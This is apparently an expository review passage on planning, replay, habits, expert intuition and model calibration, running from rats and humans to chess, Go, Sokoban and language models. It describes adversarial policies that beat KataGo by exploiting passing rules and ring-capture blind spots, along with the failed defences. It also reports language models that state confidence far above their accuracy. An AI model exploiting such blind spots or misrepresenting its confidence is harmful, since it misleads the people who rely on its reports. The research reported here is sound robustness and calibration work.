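A possible mechanism is *replay* in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Cells there become active in sequence as a rat moves through a maze, and the same sequences reappear when the rat rests or sleeps. Replay can also occur just before a choice, when it could support lookahead.

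An animal has time to replay only some of its memories. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that the most useful ones to replay are those with the highest product of two quantities:

priority = gain × need

*Gain* is the additional reward the animal can expect from a state because the replay changes its choice there. *Need* measures how often the animal expects to be in that state, with sooner visits counting more than later ones. In the maze with food worth 8 on the left and 6 on the right, suppose the left food becomes worthless and one replay corrects the stored value. The animal would then turn right and get 6 instead of 0, for a gain of 6. If its need for the junction is 0.9, the priority is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. If the right food had instead dropped from 6 to 4, replaying the right turn would have a priority of zero, because the animal would turn left anyway.

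In Mattar and Daw's simulations, this rule reproduced several patterns from recordings of rats, including replay that runs backwards from a place where the animal has just found a reward. But calculating the exact gain requires working out the update first. The model therefore describes which memories would be best to replay, but not how the brain could identify them with little computation.

A simpler approach, *prioritized sweeping*, gives priority to states that led to a surprising result. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for something similar in 24 people who played thieves searching buildings for money. In each building, a first choice led to one of two rooms, where a second choice led to money. Participants learned the whole layout, then practised only in the two rooms. In half of the rounds, the rewards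 in these rooms changed so that a different first choice became best. After a rest, participants returned to the start and made the first choice four times without feedback.

To choose correctly, participants had to combine the new rewards with what they remembered about the layout. Brain scans during the rest periods showed how strongly task-related activity patterns reappeared. Stronger reactivation predicted a greater change in choices afterwards. Participants whose brains responded more strongly to surprising rewards also showed more reactivation.

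The experiment included rounds in which rewards varied at random but the best choice stayed the same, so surprise alone is unlikely to explain why people changed their choices. The link between replay and better choices is a correlation, and brain scans of this kind are too slow to show whether people replayed events in order. Momennejad and colleagues mention behavioural studies in which changing what people did during rest affected how well they solved such problems. These studies provide more direct evidence that the rest period matters, but not that replay is the cause.

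### Habits from plans or from repetition

If the brain distils plans into habits, an animal first works out that turning left is best, and a faster system then learns to reproduce this choice. Alternatively, the animal may become more likely to turn left just because it has often done so. Theories of habits without stored values develop this second idea. In both cases, a fixed habit would persist after the food on the left loses its value, so outcome devaluation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ordinary training cannot either, because animals usually repeat the actions they have planned.

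An experimenter could test whether habits come from repetition or from plans by blocking the right turn for several weeks while the rat knows that the better food is on the right. The rat should develop a habit of turning left if habits come from repetition, but not if they come from plans. An experimenter could also let a rat learn about the maze without ever making the turn. Distillation through replay could still produce a habit of making it, but repetition could not.

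The evidence does not settle the question. Instance theory resembles distillation in that people remember answers they first worked out, but it also requires them to encounter each problem. Momennejad and colleagues found a link between replay and choices that followed the new rewards, whereas a habit, as devaluation tests define it, would not follow them. The rats that Garr and colleagues trained extensively on ratio schedules are hard to explain either way, because they were still goal-directed after planning and repeating the same action many times. Whatever the mechanism, something else must influence when a stored response takes control.

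### What compression loses

A distilled policy is least reliable in situations that were rare during training. For example, Schultz and colleagues found that their network and the 2024 network were equally strong at ordinary chess, but theirs was 70 Elo points stronger at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. This is most likely because they had included Chess960 in its training.

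A network trained to copy a search-based engine learns mostly from positions that the engine reaches. When the network plays without search, it makes mistakes that the engine would have avoided. These lead to positions that are less common in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* therefore recommends also training the network on games it plays against itself without search.

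Distillation can also discard the plan that made a move good. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on data that gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The network could therefore start one winning line, switch to another on the next move and never finish the game. They solved this problem by having Stockfish choose the moves in won positions. Schultz and colleagues later trained their network to make such choices itself.

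Changes to the rules or goals are harder to accommodate. Suppose stalemate in chess, normally a draw, became a win for the player who causes it. A search program could use the new rule immediately and play for any stalemate it found in its search tree, but its evaluation network would still undervalue positions where stalemate was too many moves away for the search to reach. Similarly, in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, planning with a good enough model could compensate for small changes in the environment, but planning alone did not let the program adapt well to very different situations.

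A network trained to copy Stockfish has no separate record of the rules of chess that its developers could edit. If a rule changed, they would have to update Stockfish, use it to label the positions again and retrain the network, even if the new rule took only one sentence to state.

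## When fast judgement can be trusted

A fast answer is useful only if it is usually right, and whoever relies on it needs a way to tell when it is. Psychologists have studied this problem in human experts, whose first impressions are sometimes very accurate and sometimes badly wrong. Many of their findings also apply to trained networks, but a network can pass most of the same tests and still fail on cases that a human beginner would get right.

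### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree before they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Gary Klein studied experts at work, and he and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one course of action. Commanders thought of a plausible response and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan or moved on to the next idea.

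Daniel Kahneman, who went on to study errors in judgement, assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt certain that he could predict how they would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. He called this unwarranted confidence the *illusion of validity*.

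The two agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, as in Simon's account of chess players, and that it requires two conditions:

1. The environment contains valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the judge can observe and what happens next.
2. The judge has had prolonged practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not explain how, but interviews uncovered the cues they used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock prices don't meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it.

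Uncertainty alone does not rule out skill. Poker players never know which card comes next, but good players reliably find favourable bets.

Confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so weak clues that repeat each other can make people very sure. Wrong intuitions also feel the same as right ones. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, and about half the students at top American universities got it wrong.

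### Evidence from different professions

In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. He found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession *fractionated expertise* and consider it the normal case.

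Other studies compared experts with simple formulas. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63, the experts in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. Lewis Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of test scores to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new patients, the sum was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. This is a form of distillation in which the copy outperforms its teacher, because people judge the same case differently on different days and the formula removes that noise.

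This evidence is limited because researchers often judged the successful professions by the opinion of colleagues and the unsuccessful ones by comparison with the best available formula. The second test is harder, since an expert can be much better than a novice and still lose to a formula.

The first condition, predictability, is also difficult to measure separately from experts' success. Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political events are essentially unpredictable. But the experts could also have failed because feedback was slow, since a forecaster may wait years to learn the outcome. If a formula predicted the same events better than chance, we would know they were at least partly predictable.

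### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked environments concerns the second condition. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarizes the distinction as one of feedback, which is accurate and reliable in a kind environment but missing or biased in a wicked one. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting.

His best-known example of a wicked environment is a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many then fell ill because he had infected them. Each case seemed to confirm his skill, so more practice would have made him more confident. The story illustrates the mechanism, but as an anecdote it does not show how common such environments are.

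A judge does not improve without feedback, and learns the wrong thing if the feedback is misleading.

### Three questions about a trained network

For a neural network, the two conditions become three questions:

- Did the training data contain the regularity that the judgement depends on?
- Was the training signal correct, and did it reflect actual outcomes?
- Does the present case resemble the training cases?

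The third question is implicit in the human version, because a nurse learns from the kind of cases she will see again. Kahneman and Klein give the counterexample of a firefighting crew in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. For a network, the question must be considered separately. The chess transformer that copied Stockfish, for example, does well on the first two questions but can still reach unfamiliar positions.

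The comparison with human experts breaks down in several places. One is the volume of practice. Chess masters need roughly 10,000 hours, far too few for the millions of games that AlphaZero played against itself, but even that many games can leave out a particular kind of position. Weak regularities are also less of a handicap for a network, which can extract them from large amounts of data and apply them consistently. (Language models that choose their words partly at random lose some of this consistency.)

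The feedback also differs. Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A rating measures whether an answer seemed good, and wrong answers can seem good. If raters favour answers that sound certain, the training rewards certainty even when the answer is wrong. Such feedback would be wicked in Hogarth's sense, however much of it there was. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which this kind of training distorted a model's internal probability estimates. That research supports the concern but does not show how much of a model's overconfidence comes from ratings.

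Human experts and artificial agents also make different kinds of errors. A human expert who faces an unusual case normally keeps the basic skills of a beginner, but a superhuman program may not, as games of Go have shown.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go should be ideal for learned judgement, because its rules are exact and every game ends with a clear result. KataGo, a strong open-source program, learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights.

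The first adversary exploited a detail of the scoring rules to make KataGo, playing without search, pass too early and lose on points. The attack worked in 99.9% of games and took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. After Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the protected program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the unprotected KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human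 players.

The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's confidence gave no useful warning that it was losing. In typical losses, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

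According to Kahneman and Klein, chess is one of the few activities in which a master never meets a truly new challenge. A Go program trained only by playing itself can still meet one, because it learns only from the positions that arise in its own games. Even perfect feedback on those games gives it no information about games it never plays.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer began a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from handmade positions containing such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues retrained it, it won 47% of games against the updated program playing at 4,096 simulations per move.

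Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer trained from scratch. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI.

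| Program under attack | Attacker | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Handmade positions, December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Handmade positions, December 2023 | retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| Handmade positions, May 2024 | retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
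| Nine rounds of training | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defences except the transformer were trained against specific attacks, and they worked well against those attacks. No defence, including the transformer, held up against new attackers. Most of the new attackers still captured rings and changed only details that matter little to a human player, such as the stones inside the ring. One exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations.

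The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, but they did not test a program trained in another way. The attacks also took a deliberate search for KataGo's weaknesses, so they are weak evidence of how reliably it plays against ordinary opponents. In ordinary play, it remains far stronger than any human.

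### Whether more search repairs the error

In the table, more search always helps KataGo against the same attacker, but by very different amounts. More search nearly stopped the new attacker after nine rounds of training. Against the original attack, raising the search from 4,096 to 10 million simulations, about 2,400 times as many, only reduced the attacker's wins from 97% to 72%. At 10 million simulations, a single move would take over an hour on good home hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

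Search inherits the network's blind spot because it uses the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning whenever it has a ring that is about to be captured. If 990 of 1,000 simulations stop before the capture and 10 reach it and find a lost position, the average is still 98%. Further search can correct this, because it now rates the opponent's capturing move as good for the opponent and simulates it more often. But the search has to reach the capture first, and this takes longer because the network gives the necessary moves a low prior.

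KataGo may be more vulnerable at high search settings than the attackers' results suggest. For efficiency, the adversary predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues found signs that more accurate predictions would help the adversary against a program that searches deeply.

A slow check works better when it does not depend on the intuition it is checking. The fixed rule about passing stopped the first attack completely because it did not use KataGo's judgement. Similarly, adding up the prices of the bat and the ball exposes the mistake however right the first answer felt. By contrast, the chess players' first solution still influenced their search, and they kept looking at its squares.

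### How well language models judge their own answers

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be correct. The model is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Stating 90% adds 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

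ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including calculations, spatial puzzles and questions that nobody could answer without having been in a certain place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

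The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had always stated 82.7% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but would still have scored 0.143, where 0 is perfect. Calibration errors also went in both directions, with Claude Opus 4.6 tending to be underconfident.

Newer models can still be very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the standard version and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

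### Confidence after reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with similar models that do not reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the ordinary version. The improvement did not come from knowing more answers, since the two models were right 72.7% and 71.8% of the time. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed steps such as considering alternatives and backtracking.

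More reasoning does not always improve a model's confidence estimates. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy on problems designed to mislead them, though it does not claim that this holds generally. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), asking reasoning models to critique their own reasoning improved calibration overall but made Claude more overconfident. For GPT-5, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, so most of the benefit came from moving from low to standard effort.

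Part of the disagreement depends on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that process images and text, reasoning usually made the probabilities of the words in an answer a worse guide to accuracy, but made agreement between several separately generated answers a better guide in all 16 comparisons. A likely reason is that once a model has written an argument for an answer, that answer becomes the obvious continuation, even if the argument is wrong. Separate attempts can reveal the mistake by reaching different conclusions, unless the model makes the same mistake every time. Similarly, more simulations from the same network did not reliably protect KataGo.

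Changing the training signal can help more directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalizes confident errors. After this training, the model assigned low confidence to most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. In Hogarth's terms, this makes the environment kinder because feedback on confidence depends on whether the answer was right.

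### Forecasting success on open problems

Models get less useful feedback on questions that nobody has answered yet. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It stated a probability for each, and copies of the model worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly worded, which left 87.

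The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine of the problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by stating 10% for every problem. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a promising way to simplify a problem as nearly a complete proof. This resembles the human tendency to be confident in a coherent story.

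The way the problems were selected probably exaggerated the gap. If a forecaster's estimates contain random errors, choosing only problems with high estimates favours those whose estimates were too high by chance. The study also tested only forecasts of the model's own success in one field, and a model could be much better or worse at forecasting elections or prices.

Even so, the forecasts helped distinguish the problems the model solved from those it didn't. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but should expect most of those attempts to fail.

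## Pausing to think in rats and in trained networks

An agent that cannot rely on its first response can delay acting to compare its options. Rats in a maze sometimes stop at a fork and look down one path and then the other before they choose. In the 1930s, psychologists named this behaviour *vicarious trial and error*, on the assumption that the rat tries out the paths in its mind instead of running down them. Some artificial networks also delay their moves. A delay can have many causes, so researchers have looked inside brains and networks to find out what happens during it.

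### Rats at a fork

Karl Muenzinger and Edward Tolman both studied the behaviour. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes one of Tolman's experiments, in which rats chose between a black door that led to a reward and a white door that led to an empty room. The rats turned their heads from one door to the other, more often when they began to learn and less often once their performance had levelled off.

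Tolman distinguished three phases in rats' learning, according to *The hippocampus and exploration*. At first the rats chose at random and did not pause. Then they paused often and their choices improved. Once their performance could improve no further, they stopped pausing, but changing the task could make them pause again.

Newer experiments score pausing and head-turning automatically. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* describes a maze with two choice points in a row. At the first, the scores fell into two distinct groups, so on each lap the rats either paused or ran straight through. They paused more on most of the first ten laps of a session than after lap 50. In a *Corrigendum* to the article, Hasz and Redish (2018) state that pausing at the first choice point decreased as the rats repeated the same choice, while pausing at the second increased only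 after the maze had taken them somewhere unexpected.

This decline resembles the change from goal-directed actions to habits, but a rat may stop pausing because it is no longer uncertain, not because it has formed a habit. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, a simulated rat paused only until it had learned which side held the reward, and started pausing again when the reward moved. People also stop and look around when they are unsure of the way, as *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* notes.

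### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which become active when an animal enters a particular location. Different cells respond to different locations, so researchers can estimate from their combined activity which place the hippocampus is representing. Usually this is where the rat is.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, made such estimates for rats in T-shaped mazes. As the rats made a decision, the estimated location swept forward, first down one path and then down the other. It moved ahead of the rats more than behind them, so it probably wasn't a memory of the path they had just taken. In his thesis, Johnson (2008) reports that these sweeps happened when the rats paused, and that they depended on the task and the rat's experience.

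Search also requires evaluating each option. *Conflict between place and response navigation strategies* notes that, during pauses, brief representations of reward appear in two other regions, the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. Redish (2016), in *Vicarious trial and error*, reviewed the behaviour in light of the recordings and interpreted it as deliberation, in which the rat mentally assesses its options before deciding. On this interpretation, its behaviour during a pause meets the definition of search. However, the recordings do not show that the reward signals evaluate the path in the sweep, since the two could occur together without depending on each other.

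Damaging the hippocampus tests more directly whether the region matters. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, studied rats that had to find a reward whose location kept changing. Rats with hippocampal lesions chose less accurately and paused less than other rats before they had found the reward. The evidence from visual tasks is mixed, according to *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*. A lesion also removes much more than the sweeps, since rats need the hippocampus to remember places.

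### Hesitation and memory as alternatives

A pausing rat may only be hesitating between two learned responses of nearly equal strength, turning towards one path and then the other without imagining where either leads. Hesitation would also be most common early in learning, fade once one response became stronger and return after the task changed. The timing of the pauses therefore cannot distinguish hesitation from planning.

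Accuracy is somewhat more informative about whether rats deliberate when they pause. *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error* reports that pauses were far more likely to lead to correct choices than to incorrect ones. Hesitation alone would not improve a choice, but looking at the surroundings for longer might, especially when there is a visible cue such as the colour of a door. A rat's accuracy can also rise over the same laps in which it pauses most. The forward sweeps are stronger evidence for deliberation because we would not expect them from hesitation alone.

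Later recordings complicate the link between sweeps and pauses. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found hippocampal activity that alternated between two upcoming paths about eight times per second. The alternation followed the *theta rhythm*, a regular oscillation that is strongest when rats move or pay attention. Because the alternation was constant, a rat does not have to stop for its hippocampus to represent more than one future. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation became stronger as rats approached the decision point but did not appear to control their choice directly.

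It is similarly unclear whether the replay of place-cell sequences is planning. Patai and Spiers (2021) associate replay with bursts of activity during sleep and quiet waking, unlike the sweeps that follow the theta rhythm. Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that replay reflected past experience more than the rat's next choice, whereas one might expect replay before a choice to predict that choice if it were planning. This suggests that at least some replay keeps memories intact or trains stored responses.

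A mismatch between replay and the next choice doesn't rule out a search, because an agent that compares several routes also represents the ones it rejects. But a search should concentrate on routes that are currently available and worth considering, so a preference for routes from the past is hard to explain as part of a search.

In *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) recorded from mice that chose their own routes and set out to find water whenever they liked. Activity in the hippocampus distinguished between overlapping routes. Such activity could help an animal keep track of a route it has already chosen, but does not require the animal to have compared that route with others.

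### Replay before choices in people

Researchers can also vary how useful planning is and check whether replay changes. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with 24 people in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times per second.

Participants learned two separate "worlds". Each world had two paths of three pictures, and each path led to between 0 and 9 points. The points changed gradually, so participants had to keep track of them. Each world had two starting screens, which used different symbols for the same two paths. A person who had just earned 9 points from one screen and then saw the other had to work out which new symbol led to the same path.

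Before a choice, the brain activity associated with successive pictures on a path appeared in order, about 70 milliseconds apart. This replay was stronger when the starting screen had changed since the person's last visit to that world, making planning more useful. The change did not affect replay of the other world's paths. After people had seen their points, replay instead favoured paths they had visited less often recently, which could protect older memories.

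The timing of replay may therefore explain some of the conflict between the studies of rats. Wimmer and colleagues describe findings on replay and later choices in rodents as inconsistent, and suggest that the relationship could depend on the task. Their main analysis combined the two paths available in the current world. It links replay to the need for planning, but does not show that people compared the paths during replay or that replay determined which one they took.

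### A network that can move or imagine

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a network that can pause to think while playing a game in a 4 × 4 maze with a hidden reward. After the network finds the reward, the game moves it to a random square, and it tries to return to the reward as often as possible. Each maze lasts 20 seconds, so pausing leaves less time to move.

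At every step, the network can move to a neighbouring square, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route, which takes 120. To imagine a route, it does the following:

1. It picks a move at random according to its current policy.
2. A learned model predicts the square that this move would lead to.
3. The process repeats from the imagined square until the network predicts that it has reached the goal or has imagined eight moves.
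4. The imagined moves, and whether they reached the goal, become part of the network's input at its next real step.

Imagining a route takes as much time as 0.3 moves, so it is worthwhile if it shortens the journey by more than 0.3 moves on average. Jensen and colleagues gave the network the ability to imagine routes but let it learn when to do so. After training, it imagined a route on about 30% of its steps. Because these steps are short, they take up only about 11% of the time. In 20 seconds, the network would make roughly 44 moves and imagine 19 routes.

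Several tests showed that the network used the content of these routes. When Jensen and colleagues made it imagine more routes before it set out, it needed fewer moves to reach the goal, and the benefit continued up to at least 15 routes. The benefit was much smaller when they withheld the results from the network, so extra processing time alone could not explain it. The network also collected fewer rewards when they prevented it from imagining routes, or when they kept the number of routes the same but shuffled their timing.

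The network became more likely to take the first move of an imagined route if that route reached the goal, and less likely if it did not. The trained network's weights stayed fixed, so imagining a route changed only its current activity, whereas in Dyna it changes stored values. The model has a single policy rather than the two competing systems that Daw and colleagues proposed. Repeated lookahead refines this policy, and the network can act on it at any stage.

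### Comparison with 94 people and with rats

Jensen and colleagues had 94 people play the same game online. They estimated thinking time by taking each response time and subtracting the time the player normally needed to see the board and press a key. They measured this delay in separate rounds in which the game showed the best path. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a new journey. The network imagined more routes in the same situations.

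The match is weaker for individual decisions. The average correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's probability of imagining a route was 0.186. Distance to the goal, a much simpler measure, had a higher correlation with thinking time, at 0.272. After Jensen and colleagues accounted for distance, the network's correlation was 0.070, which is reliably above zero but corresponds to only about half a percent of the variation in thinking time. Most of the network's success comes from people and the network both thinking more when the goal is farther away.

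They also reanalysed recordings from rats that kept returning to a "home" location in a maze whose walls changed between sessions. Replays passed through walls less often and reached the home location more often than chance would predict. If a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat's next step was more likely to match the replay's first step. This was not true on trips to a reward whose location the rat did not yet know.

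These results fit planning, but a rat might also replay the way home because it is already about to run there. Jensen and colleagues therefore compared successive replays within a single stop. The second and third replays reached home more often than the first, though the evidence was weaker for the second (p = 0.068) than for the third (p = 0.009). This pattern would be expected if each replay improved the policy that generates the next. It could also occur if rats tended to stop replaying once a replay had reached home, but this is less likely because the experimenters imposed a delay of 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward became available.

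The same delay made the length of the stop uninformative. The rats had to wait anyway, so they did not wait longer when they were further from the goal, as people do. The evidence for planning in this experiment came entirely from the recordings.

### The Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on this game with model-free reinforcement learning and gave it no search procedure. The network still rivalled programs that plan with a model, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues inferred from this behaviour that it had learned to plan, much as Tolman had based his conclusion about rats on their behaviour.

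The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. The network keeps these numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue computations it began on earlier moves.

Two groups have studied this type of network and define planning differently. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as *planning* if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A network has a plan if researchers can read its future actions from its internal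 activity and change those actions by changing the activity. It *searches* only if it also compares several complete or partial plans and selects the one with the highest predicted value.

A system can have a plan without searching. For instance, a driver who follows memorized directions has a sequence of future turns in mind but does not compare it with any other.

### Reading and changing the network's plans

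Both groups used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, the probe predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

A probe could be accurate because it had learned to solve the puzzle itself. Bush and colleagues checked this by also training probes on the board alone, and these did much worse. But information can be present in a network without affecting its behaviour. Both groups therefore used *causal interventions*, in which researchers change a network's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

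Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short and a long solution and tried to make the network take the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect boxes in difficult standard puzzles.

| Intervention | Success | Success with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues: player takes the longer path | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| Bush and colleagues: box takes the longer path | 56–81%, depending on the layer | 4–32% |
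| Taufeeque and colleagues: box moves in a chosen direction | 49% on average | not reported |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: at least one of three directions works | 82% | not reported |

The 82% figure comes from a more lenient test. If each of three attempts worked 49% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work in 87% of cases. The 82% is therefore not evidence of a stronger effect than the 49% average.

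Interventions often failed when they would have made the network push a box against a wall from which it could not be recovered. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the network towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. One likely reason is that they had changed only a single square, so the rest of the network's activity still contained the original plan.

### Pacing in circles

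Taufeeque and colleagues then gave the network more time by showing it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Six of these *thinking steps* at the start raised the share of puzzles it solved by 4.7%. During the extra steps, the plan that the probe decoded became longer and more accurate. The network solved some puzzles only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in those puzzles onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the remaining boxes.

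The network also gained time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle back to the same square without touching a box. Each step subtracts 0.1 points and solving the puzzle adds 10, so a four-step circle makes up for the lost points if it raises the chance of a solution by about four percentage points.

Several results indicate that this *pacing* gives the network time to compute:

- Most circles began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can do the most damage.
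- Plans were less accurate at the start of a circle than at the same stage of other games, and they improved about 60% faster during circles than during other steps.
- Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.
- When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the puzzles.

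They also trained new versions of the networks that were penalized less for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these networks did so, but the total number of steps they spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. This would be expected if the circles mainly serve to delay the next push.

Once the network has made a puzzle unsolvable, it also walks in circles until time runs out, but not for this purpose. An observer who saw only the movements could easily mistake these circles for planning.

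### Whether the network searches

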